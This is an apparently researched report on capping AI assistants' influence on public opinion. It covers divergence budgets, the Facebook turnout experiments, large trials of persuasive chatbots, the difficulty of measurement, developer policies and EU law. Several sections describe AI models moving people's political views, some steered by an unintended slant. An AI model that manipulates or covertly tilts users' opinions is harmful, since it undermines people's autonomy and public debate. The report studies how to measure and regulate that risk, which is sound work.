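The difference is much greater if the operator knows that people average each other's opinions, because influence then adds up linearly. Suppose 10,000 people consult the assistant in each of 100 rounds, for a million exchanges in all. Each answer moves the user's opinion by 0.02 in the direction of the answer's slant. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.1 and receives as much attention as they give, so the amplification factor for repeated pushes is 10.

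If 54% of answers lean in favour, the average push is 0.02 × (0.54 − 0.46) = 0.0016 per round. The mean opinion ends up about 0.016 (give or take 0.0005) higher than if no answer had moved anyone, so a collective constraint of 0.02 is almost certain to hold.

The tilt is 4 percentage points, 400 times what the divergence budget permits. The exchanges use about 3,200 nats, 160,000 times the budget. The budget is this strict because its guarantee must hold however society responds, which includes protecting a regulator against a tipping point that may not exist. Research into how people influence each other could allow a somewhat looser budget.

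### Choosing a baseline

The guarantee covers only the difference between the AI and the baseline. If both lean towards nuclear power 60% of the time, the AI uses none of its budget, no matter how much they move opinion compared with having no AI. If the baseline leans 60% one way, an AI that gives both sides equal weight uses 0.02 nats in a single exchange, which is the entire budget for a million exchanges.

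The problem is easier for copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) requires a model's outputs to stay within a set number of bits of those of a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. A developer can build the safe model by leaving that work out of its training data. This doesn't work for political opinion, because a model trained without any couldn't discuss politics.

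Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose a baseline that depends on the user. It could be what the user would see without filtering, such as posts in chronological order. The platform's feed must contain similar information, and an auditor can check this without access to private user data. The researchers find that the requirement need not reduce the platform's performance much. However, it applies to each feed separately, so it doesn't by itself limit the total effect on a population. A chatbot also has no obvious counterpart to a chronological feed, because its answers don't exist until it writes them.

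Other rules don't specify a neutral output. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) considers rules that require a platform to behave similarly for certain pairs of inputs, such as giving left-leaning and right-leaning users similar medical advice on COVID-19. These rules are close in form to differential privacy. They would prevent an assistant from telling each side something different, but not from pushing everyone in the same direction.

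An operator might use last year's model as the baseline because it already exists and its effects are at least familiar. But if the operator compares each year's model with the one before, the baseline drifts, just as it does when a recommender's cap follows the user's current opinion.

### Harmless wording and useful facts

Divergence measures how often two models write different things, not how much the difference influences anyone. If the baseline begins half of its answers with "Certainly" and the AI begins all of them that way, each answer uses 0.69 nats, which is 35 times the allowance for a million exchanges. Yet this difference probably doesn't change anyone's view of nuclear power.

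The operator could instead sort answers into a few categories, such as "for", "against" and "neutral", and measure only the divergence between the shares in each. By the data-processing inequality, this figure can't be larger than the divergence between the full texts. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption that differences within a category influence nobody. An AI could violate that assumption by making its "for" answers much more persuasive while keeping the shares the same.

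True information uses up the budget too. Suppose a rumour of a reactor accident turns out to be false. The baseline, trained before the news, corrects the rumour 10% of the time, and the AI corrects it 99% of the time. One exchange then uses about 2.2 nats, or 110 times the whole budget. Giving the baseline the same news reports would solve much of this, though someone would have to decide which reports are factual. Only differences in how the two models present the facts would then count against the budget.

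*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) finds the same conflict in the advice that AI gives to companies. Park models a vendor's safety training as a limit on how far a system's recommendations can diverge from its usual ones. If a system recommends an option 90% of the time, a company needs at least 0.51 nats of divergence to make it favour the alternative. At 99%, the company needs at least 1.61 nats. A tight limit blocks harmful recommendations, but also legitimate changes when circumstances differ. Park compared an open model before and after such training and found that the training made it substantially less able to change its recommendation, even for good reasons.

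Privacy researchers haven't escaped this trade-off either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection. The field aims to postpone that point for as long as possible. An assistant that is useful to millions of people is bound to change what some of them believe, so a budget that counts every change will run out.

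### Divergence limits already in use

The tools for an influence budget partly exist, because AI developers already limit divergence for other reasons. When they train a model further, they commonly penalise it for diverging from a reference model, so that it keeps its knowledge and abilities. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason for an appropriate length of time, shows that such a penalty is mathematically equivalent to a divergence budget.

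The training penalty can't replace a privacy-style budget, though. It doesn't add up divergence over all the exchanges after release, and the reference model is usually an earlier version that nobody chose for its political neutrality. A penalty averaged over many kinds of question could also allow a large divergence on nuclear power if the model barely changed its answers about cooking.

The copyright research shows how a limit that applies only to single exchanges can fail. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that its guarantee covers one prompt but not many, and proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable someone to copy a work word for word.

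Nobody appears to have published a privacy-style budget for an AI system's influence on public opinion, but some recent work applies the same mathematics to related problems. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) sets a budget for personalised banners, ads and recommendations. The budget limits what outsiders can infer about consumers from the content they receive, not how much that content influences them.

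Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, study people who manipulate a regulator. A traveller might pretend to dislike public transport to get a larger subsidy for using it. The regulator learns each person's preferences from their past choices, so the traveller has to keep making choices that fit the pretence. Araldo and colleagues use divergence, the data-processing inequality and Pinsker's inequality to bound how much the traveller can gain. The bound is tighter when the honest and pretended preferences are harder to tell apart.

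## What experiments on voters can measure

A privacy-style budget needs no facts about people, but it permits almost no influence. An operator that wants looser caps has to know the direct effect of an exchange, how much of that effect lasts, and how much more opinion moves once people talk to each other. Researchers have measured the direct effect many times and the other two much less often. The best-known attempt to measure what people pass on to their friends involved no AI at all. (Worked numbers are again derivations unless a named paper supplies them.)

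### Facebook's voting message in 2010

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every adult American who opened Facebook saw a reminder to vote. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe how they turned the reminder into a randomized trial with three conditions:

- About 60 million users saw a "social message". It encouraged them to vote and had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and up to six pictures of friends who had.
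- About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures.
- About 613,000 users saw no message.

People can click a button without voting, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Users who saw the social message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

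To estimate the indirect effect, the researchers ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and called the top fifth "close friends", of whom the average user had about ten. Each close friend who received the social message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Together, a user's close friends raised the chance of voting by about 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the direct effect.

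Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment caused about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through friends. Together, these votes equal 0.14% of the voting-age population and about 5.7 times the direct votes. The estimates leave out users the researchers couldn't match to a voting record. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* instead applied the 0.39-point effect to all 61 million users and estimated 238,000 direct votes.

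### When the control group has friends

An ordinary randomized trial compares people who received something with people who didn't. Here it would have found the 0.39-point effect but missed the 1.8-point effect. Since 98% of users saw the social message, someone in the control group with ten close friends usually had nine or ten who had seen it. Those friends raised turnout about equally in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal their influence.

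The same thing happens with opinions under the averaging rule. Suppose a random half of a large population uses an assistant that pushes each user's opinion up by 0.2 points in every round. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.1 and gives the rest of their weight to the average opinion of the whole population. In the long run, users end up 1.1 points above where they started and non-users 0.9 points above. The difference between the two groups in the trial is 0.2 points, which is the correct direct effect. But the population's mean opinion has moved by 1 point, and it would move by 2 if everyone used the assistant.

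Hu and colleagues show how the two effects separate in a simple case, based on a study of farmers who attended training sessions about insurance. A farmer's chance of buying insurance depends on whether the farmer attended and on the share of the farmer's friends who did:

chance of buying = baseline + β · (attended or not) + γ · (share of friends who attended)

The average direct effect is then β, the average indirect effect is γ, and sending everyone to a session raises purchases by β + γ. With the 2010 Facebook estimates, β is 0.39 and γ is 1.8, so the total effect is about 2.2 points.

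Estimating γ requires comparing people with different numbers of treated friends, and in Facebook's experiment those numbers varied little. About four in five people with ten close friends would have had all ten see the social message, and most of the others would have had nine. The figure of 1.8 is therefore an extrapolation from the effect of one or two friends not seeing the message to the effect of all ten not seeing it. This is reasonable if each friend adds the same amount, but not near a tipping point.

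### Doubts, and a second experiment

The statistician Andrew Gelman told National Geographic that the effects of friends were so small that they sounded "like zero to me". He also warned that anyone who searches among tiny effects for statistically significant ones will find some that don't replicate. The political scientist David Nickerson found the result hard to interpret because of how the researchers had matched users to voting records, but he considered it the best available estimate of how online advertising affects behaviour offline.

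The statistical test is open to criticism too. Bond and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the record of who had received which message, keeping the friendships fixed, to see what results chance alone would produce. In 95% of the shuffles the effect per close friend lay between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed 0.224 was slightly above the range. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, explain that simple shuffling gives exact answers only for the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody. If a message can affect its recipient, nobody knows how that person would have acted under a different shuffle. The review *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) concludes that the 2010 analysis didn't properly account for direct effects, and that a follow-up study corrected the problem.

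In that follow-up, *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and matched about 15 million users to voting records. This time they tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the news feed posts that told users which friends had voted.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
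| Effect of all close friends together | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Votes caused directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Votes caused through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Amplification factor | 5.7 | 3 |

The indirect effect was again larger than the direct one, and again outside the range expected from chance. It came only from the banner, and a person's chance of voting barely changed when friends saw the posts in their feeds.

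The two experiments are good evidence that encouragement to vote spreads between close friends, but poor evidence for any particular amplification factor. Their estimates differ by almost a factor of two, partly because the 2012 study counted only the top tenth of friendships as close. An operator that used the lower estimate when the higher one was right would set its caps nearly twice as high as it should. Friends can also see and encourage voting, and neither experiment measured whether support for a policy spreads in the same way.

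### How far a chatbot moves opinion

Trials of chatbots measure opinions directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest. Each of 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

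They also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
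| Tailoring the argument to the user | 0.4 points |

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is the result that matters most for caps. They are about the same size, but one moved people 3.5 points further than the other because OpenAI had changed the later stages of its training. An operator therefore can't assume that a measurement of one version applies to the next.

Most of these differences corresponded to how many factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, whether or not the claim was true. If this relationship held for small shifts, a single one-sided claim would shift opinion by more than the cap of 0.2 points per round derived earlier from the averaging rule. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

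A companion paper in *Nature*, by Lin and colleagues, tested whether models could change voters' support for candidates rather than their views on policy issues. Brief chats moved people in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, bots that argued for Trump moved Harris voters towards him, and bots that argued for Harris moved Trump voters towards her.

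Newer trials have found larger effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In its first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video advertisement raised it by 13.5. These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale. Instructing the models to use information made no overall difference. It helped some models slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so an operator can't safely assume that a result for one model holds for another. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a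 generic message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion by about 14 points in the first two studies. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An operator could impose a similar limit without measuring anyone's opinion, but the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

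The trials are limited evidence about an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas an operator may worry mainly about a slight lean in answers that nobody designed to persuade. According to *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), nearly all such research has relied on paid participants in laboratory settings. The effect also depends on what users believe about the system. On all 60 issues tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people moved at least 2 points less when they knew that the chatbot was meant to persuade them.

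A shift in opinion may not predict a change in behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A collective constraint on petitions or votes therefore needs separate measurements of those actions.

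### What lasts, and what repetition adds

To estimate stubbornness, an operator has to see whether people drift back toward their earlier views after the persuasion stops. Follow-up surveys provide some evidence. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants were contacted again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

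No single value of stubbornness fits both results. If people lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, only 0.01% of the original shift would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. The trials used different models and participants, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the shift fades within weeks and part lasts much longer, as if the conversation had slightly moved the opinion people return to.

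The lasting part matters most for a system that people use all the time. Suppose Ann has such a conversation about nuclear power every month. If each one permanently shifts her view by 1.9 points and the shifts add up, she will have moved about 23 points after a year. If the later conversations only repeat arguments she has already heard, she may move little beyond the first 1.9 points. The trials can't distinguish these cases because they measured the lasting effect of one conversation, not a series. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

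Few studies examine repeated use, and none of those found for this report settles the question. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults. Each person talked to the same model every time about one topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each session, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The published design doesn't include a group that had no conversations, and people's reports of their own change are a weak substitute for one. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually receptive to the chatbot or unusually interested in the topic.

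*Tailored to you* (2026) also follows people over time as they use language models that adapt to them. The outcomes it reports include how close people feel to the model, how much they rely on it and whether they take its advice, but not their political opinions.

### People who never used the chatbot

Evidence on indirect effects is even scarcer. None of the chatbot trials above followed the friends or families of the people whom the AI persuaded, so they didn't measure whether those people went on to change anyone else's views.

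*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment. The researchers paired people for online conversations about a divisive political issue and gave one person in some pairs an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person, who had no assistant, rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. The experiment shows that an AI can affect someone who never uses it, but because the assistant was meant to improve the conversation, it doesn't show how far a persuasive chatbot's influence would spread.

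Röttger and colleagues' experiment on AI-assisted paragraphs also didn't track whether influence spread from readers to other people. An operator that needs an amplification factor for opinions would therefore have to take one from the Facebook studies of turnout or from a mathematical model.

### Checking a cap of 0.2 points

Even the direct effect is hard to measure when it is as small as a cap requires. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale vary between people with a standard deviation of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs

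n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (25 / 0.2)² ≈ 245,000

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because the effect is squared, a cap half as large needs four times as many people. By comparison, the 2025 trials used 76,977 people in total.

Showing that a system complies can take even more people. If its true effect is 0.1 points, an experiment needs about 770,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the effect is below the 0.2-point cap.

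The 2012 Facebook experiment had this problem with real voters. About 14.5 million people saw both the banner and the posts, but only 150,139 saw neither, and the smaller group limits the precision. The 95% interval for the direct effect ran from 0.03 to 0.44 points. If the researchers had split the same people evenly, the margin of error would have been about 0.05 points instead of 0.2. Jones and colleagues say they kept the control group small so that most users would have the same experience on election day.

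Asking people's opinions before the experiment as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.9, detecting a shift of 0.2 points requires about 47,000 people per group instead of 245,000. But each result covers only one topic and one version of a model. An independent auditor testing 60 topics would need 5.6 million participants, and would have to start again after the next update. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such experiments on its own service if enough users answered the survey questions, but the regulator would then depend on the company for the evidence.

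Testing the collective constraint itself may be easier. Suppose a regulator chooses towns at random, has the assistant discuss nuclear power in half of them and decline to in the rest, and then compares average opinion. If the towns' averages differ for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a total effect of 2 points would take about 16 towns per group, while detecting one of 0.2 points would take almost 1,600. So if conversation multiplies a push of 0.2 points into a shift of 2, an experiment on whole towns can detect the shift much more easily than an experiment on individuals can detect the initial push.

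This experiment would also capture indirect effects within each town, but it would miss some that cross town borders, since people in the comparison towns have friends and relatives elsewhere. It would have to run long enough for opinions to settle, and it would reveal a breach only after the assistant had moved opinion in the towns that received it.

### Why nobody can observe one person's shift

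A larger sample can't show how far Ann herself moved. If she rates nuclear power at 50 before a conversation and 54 after it, the assistant may have moved her by 4 points. She may also have read the scale differently the second time, or changed her mind while thinking about the question.

A control group shows only the average answer people would have given without the conversation. An average effect of 0.2 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.2, or that one person in a hundred moved by 20 and the rest not at all. It could also mean that 51% of people moved up by 10 points and 49% moved down by 10.

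So an operator can never verify directly that it has kept within a cap bᵢ for every person i. It can verify a limit on the average push and repeat the measurement for groups such as new users, heavy users or people with large followings. But a country has few people with large followings, so a trial limited to them may be too small to detect an effect.

### Evidence that persuasion is weak

David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers on chatbots, told Scientific American that the results go against the prevailing view that people's minds about politics are extremely hard to change. Some political scientists who hold that view would doubt that a cap is needed.

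A lot of evidence supports that view. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers who compared chatbots with advertisements, reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with David Broockman in 2018. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections was zero. Some campaigns persuaded voters by contacting them long before election day, but those effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 experiments by Coppock and colleagues, in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, discusses an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. Deactivation reduced voting for Trump by an estimated 0.026 units only, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.046.

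Chen and colleagues' trial also calls for caution, because its survey probably exaggerates the effects of both the chatbot and the advertisement it was compared with. The advertisement, an ordinary one, raised support for a policy by 13.5 points within minutes. If real advertisements did that to everyone who saw them, campaigns would regularly cause large shifts in public opinion, and they don't. Paid participants are attentive, hear only one side and answer immediately afterwards. The ratio between the two effects may be more reliable than either number. On immigration, the chatbot was about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advertisement, so if the advertisement has a tiny effect outside the survey, the chatbot's effect would probably be tiny too.

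A chatbot's effect on public opinion also depends on how many people talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that people may not choose to sit through long, fact-filled political conversations without being paid. If a tenth of adults had one such conversation a year, all with a chatbot that argues for nuclear power, and the 2026 results held for them, average opinion across the country would move by 1.3 points at first. About 0.2 points would remain ten months later.

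These findings are a good reason not to treat 9 or 14 points as the effect of everyday use, but they don't show that a widely used assistant stays within a strict cap. Most field experiments are far too small to rule out an effect of 0.2 points. They also usually measure what one more contact adds in an election already full of messages, and the thousandth message may add nothing even if the first hundred did. The deactivation experiment removed people from Facebook but left their friends on it, so it would have missed much of any indirect effect. Voters are also hard to persuade about candidates, because most already know which party they prefer. People may be easier to persuade on a technical question they have never thought about.

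### Do rival influences cancel out?

In a contested election, each side's campaign may cancel out the other's effect, which would explain why opinion often moves so little despite heavy spending. This differs from the claim that persuasion is weak, because it implies that a persuader without an opponent could move opinion much more. For example, two opposing campaigns might produce no net change even if either one would move opinion by 5 points on its own.

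One assistant with a consistent lean is closer to the second case. Political parties answer each other's advertisements, but they may not respond to a slight lean in millions of private conversations, because they don't know about it. If critics noticed the lean and publicised it, the assistant would probably lose some of its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased.

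Competition between users of the same system doesn't cancel the system's influence either. Suppose both sides of a referendum campaign on nuclear power use the same company's model to write to voters. If it argues equally well for each, their efforts may balance. But if it moves readers 5 points towards support when it argues in favour and 4 points towards opposition when it argues against, and both sides reach everyone, average support still rises by about a point. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company could also decide which positions its model will argue for. Two campaigns with equal access to the most persuasive model would then be evenly matched, but both would depend on the company that supplies it.

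## Limits on influence in company policies and European law

AI companies and the European Union already have rules about influence on opinion, most of them written with deliberate manipulation in mind. None of these rules contains a figure for how far an AI system may move a person or a population. Some could still serve as a cap, provided that somebody can check them and that a small bias shared by every conversation would break them. (Worked numbers are again derivations unless a named source supplies them.)

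### Instructions to the model

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, states the collective problem most clearly. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its opinions. Because many people send similar messages, Anthropic also asks Claude to treat each reply as a policy, by imagining everyone who might plausibly have sent a given message and choosing the response that works best across all of them.

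The policy test applies the limit to all exchanges of the same kind instead of to each one separately. A slightly favourable answer about nuclear power looks harmless as a reply to one user, but as a policy it is a slight push to four million users. The test works best for dangerous requests, where Claude can estimate how many of the senders might misuse an answer. With opinion, Claude has to detect a slant in its answer before it can weigh the effect, and it may fail to detect it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions were a poor guide to the slant of their edits, so a model could apply the test faithfully and still approve a biased answer.

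OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, organises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

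Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules on influence, the assistant must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Steering can include selective emphasis or leaving out certain viewpoints. An unintended lean fits the description of selective emphasis, but it is hard to call it an agenda.

On contested questions, that version told the model to be balanced by default and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance can change, so if an assistant had raised public support for reactors, the same rule would then require it to give the case for reactors more space in its answers.

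Developers who build on OpenAI's models could also switch the default off. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI sets a stricter rule for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Because the commitment covers only intentional bias, it leaves out accidents like the one in Grok's guidelines, where an instruction that didn't mention abortion tilted the explanations of posts about it.

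The October 2025 rule on political persuasion forbade content designed to manipulate the views of a specific person or demographic group, but allowed a persuasive speech for a general audience, the kind of message that can reach the most people. The rule was poorly suited to limiting shifts in average opinion, because tailoring an argument to the user added only 0.4 points to its effect in the large trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. There are other good reasons to forbid a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. OpenAI's separate usage policies did prohibit generating political messages "at scale", without specifying how many messages that is.

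### How the companies check

OpenAI does most of the testing of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite that, according to OpenAI, covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples. Such a suite can reveal that a model ignores a rule, but it can't measure a slight average lean on one topic, because that takes thousands of answers.

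Outsiders can run similar tests, because the rules are public. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out an effect on public opinion, because a judge that grades each answer separately can pass a thousand answers that all lean slightly the same way.

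The companies can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the larger revision in October.

### Thresholds for persuasive models

A company can also limit which models it releases. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models, made persuasion one of four categories of risk to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed that category and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI thus replaced a measurement of the model before release with rules about single answers and customers' conduct.

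Google added a threshold of this kind in September 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, a stricter baseline than last year's model. If a model reaches this level, Google must assess the model's safeguards and write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it to the public.

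Google's threshold is not numerical. The company calls it exploratory and acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google's own governance bodies make the decision, sometimes with advice from outside experts.

A slight lean across all conversations would almost certainly fall below this threshold. No single user's opinion would shift substantially, and the rule concerns people who misuse a persuasive model, not a company whose ordinary product leans by accident. Google also cites the slowness of the harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require the most expensive protection against theft of the model. That may be sensible for theft, but a slow shift in opinion is the kind people are least likely to notice in time to defend themselves.

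When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies have already released. If rival models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, one more model probably adds little risk. This creates a composition problem, because every company can reason this way correctly and the total risk can still be too high. Suppose ten companies' assistants each move a country's mean opinion by 0.004 in the same direction. Each company can call its own contribution small, but together they move the mean by 0.04, twice a limit of 0.02. A privacy-style budget avoids this by dividing a fixed total among the companies.

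The research behind the threshold is closer to what would be needed to set a cap. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies that randomly assign people to an AI instructed to steer them, an AI not explicitly instructed to do so, or a baseline without AI. The researchers measure people's attitudes before and after, as well as their behavior. The second group is the most relevant to an everyday assistant because it can reveal influence that nobody asked for. The studies still measure only the direct effect on participants, not any effect on their friends.

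### The European rules and the gap between them

Tsirtsis and colleagues end their study of AI-edited posts by arguing that it is "problematic" but "still legal" in the European Union for a model to slant what people write and read about politics. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this obliges anyone to test for a political lean or disclose one. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The researchers read this term as covering illegal, false or discriminatory content and widespread disinformation, so they doubt that it covers a slanted edit to a post, which can be lawful and accurate.

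That duty also applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that slanted posts in the study, on about 15 trillion word fragments. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, the training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. But a small model can influence more people than a large one if it is in a more popular app.

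Another part of the AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which subjects them to strict requirements for testing and human oversight. Those requirements don't apply yet, and when they do, the word "intended" will exclude a tool that its maker offers as a way to write better posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the Act could become relevant if research established that such tools affect votes.

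The Act's labelling rules don't fill the gap. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. Developers must also mark AI output so that software can detect it, except for standard editing that doesn't substantially alter what the user wrote, so small changes are the most likely to go unmarked. Even with a clear label, readers would learn only that AI had helped with the text and not which view it had favoured.

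The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Independent auditors check their work, and approved researchers can request data. Tsirtsis and colleagues also consider this law somewhat inadequate. They believe slanted edits could harm civic discourse, but they expect judges to want proof of a causal link. They also note that the edits are neither false nor misleading in the usual sense.

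They also doubt that the EU would enforce the duty. According to a report they cite, every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

### A wider reading

The two laws can be read more broadly than this argument suggests. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse, so a platform can't wait for proof of harm before it assesses the risk. The content doesn't have to be false or illegal; the article lists illegal content as a separate risk. Platforms must also consider how their recommenders and other algorithmic systems contribute, and a button that rewrites posts is an algorithmic system. On this reading, the evidence that Tsirtsis and colleagues collected already obliges a large platform to investigate, though it isn't enough to show that the platform has broken the law.

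The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is also broad. It includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. The Act's preamble mentions democratic processes and, as Tsirtsis and colleagues note, "harmful bias". But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and the smaller models in their study also slanted posts.

Their argument doesn't cover two further provisions. The first is Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain practices, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't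 otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Some of this wording suits a collective constraint. An effect on a group can be enough, the harm need not be intended, and the preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. But accumulation over time is different from accumulation across people. If an assistant moves each of ten million people by 0.02 once, nothing builds up in any of them, so a regulator would have to argue that the shift in the country's opinion is itself a significant harm to a group.

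The conditions about technique and impairment are even harder to meet. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's ability to choose. A post about nuclear power that an AI has made slightly warmer is closer to persuasion, although its author and readers may not realise that the AI added the warmth. The regulator would also have to show that people made decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. Experiments can show this for a group on average, but not for any one person.

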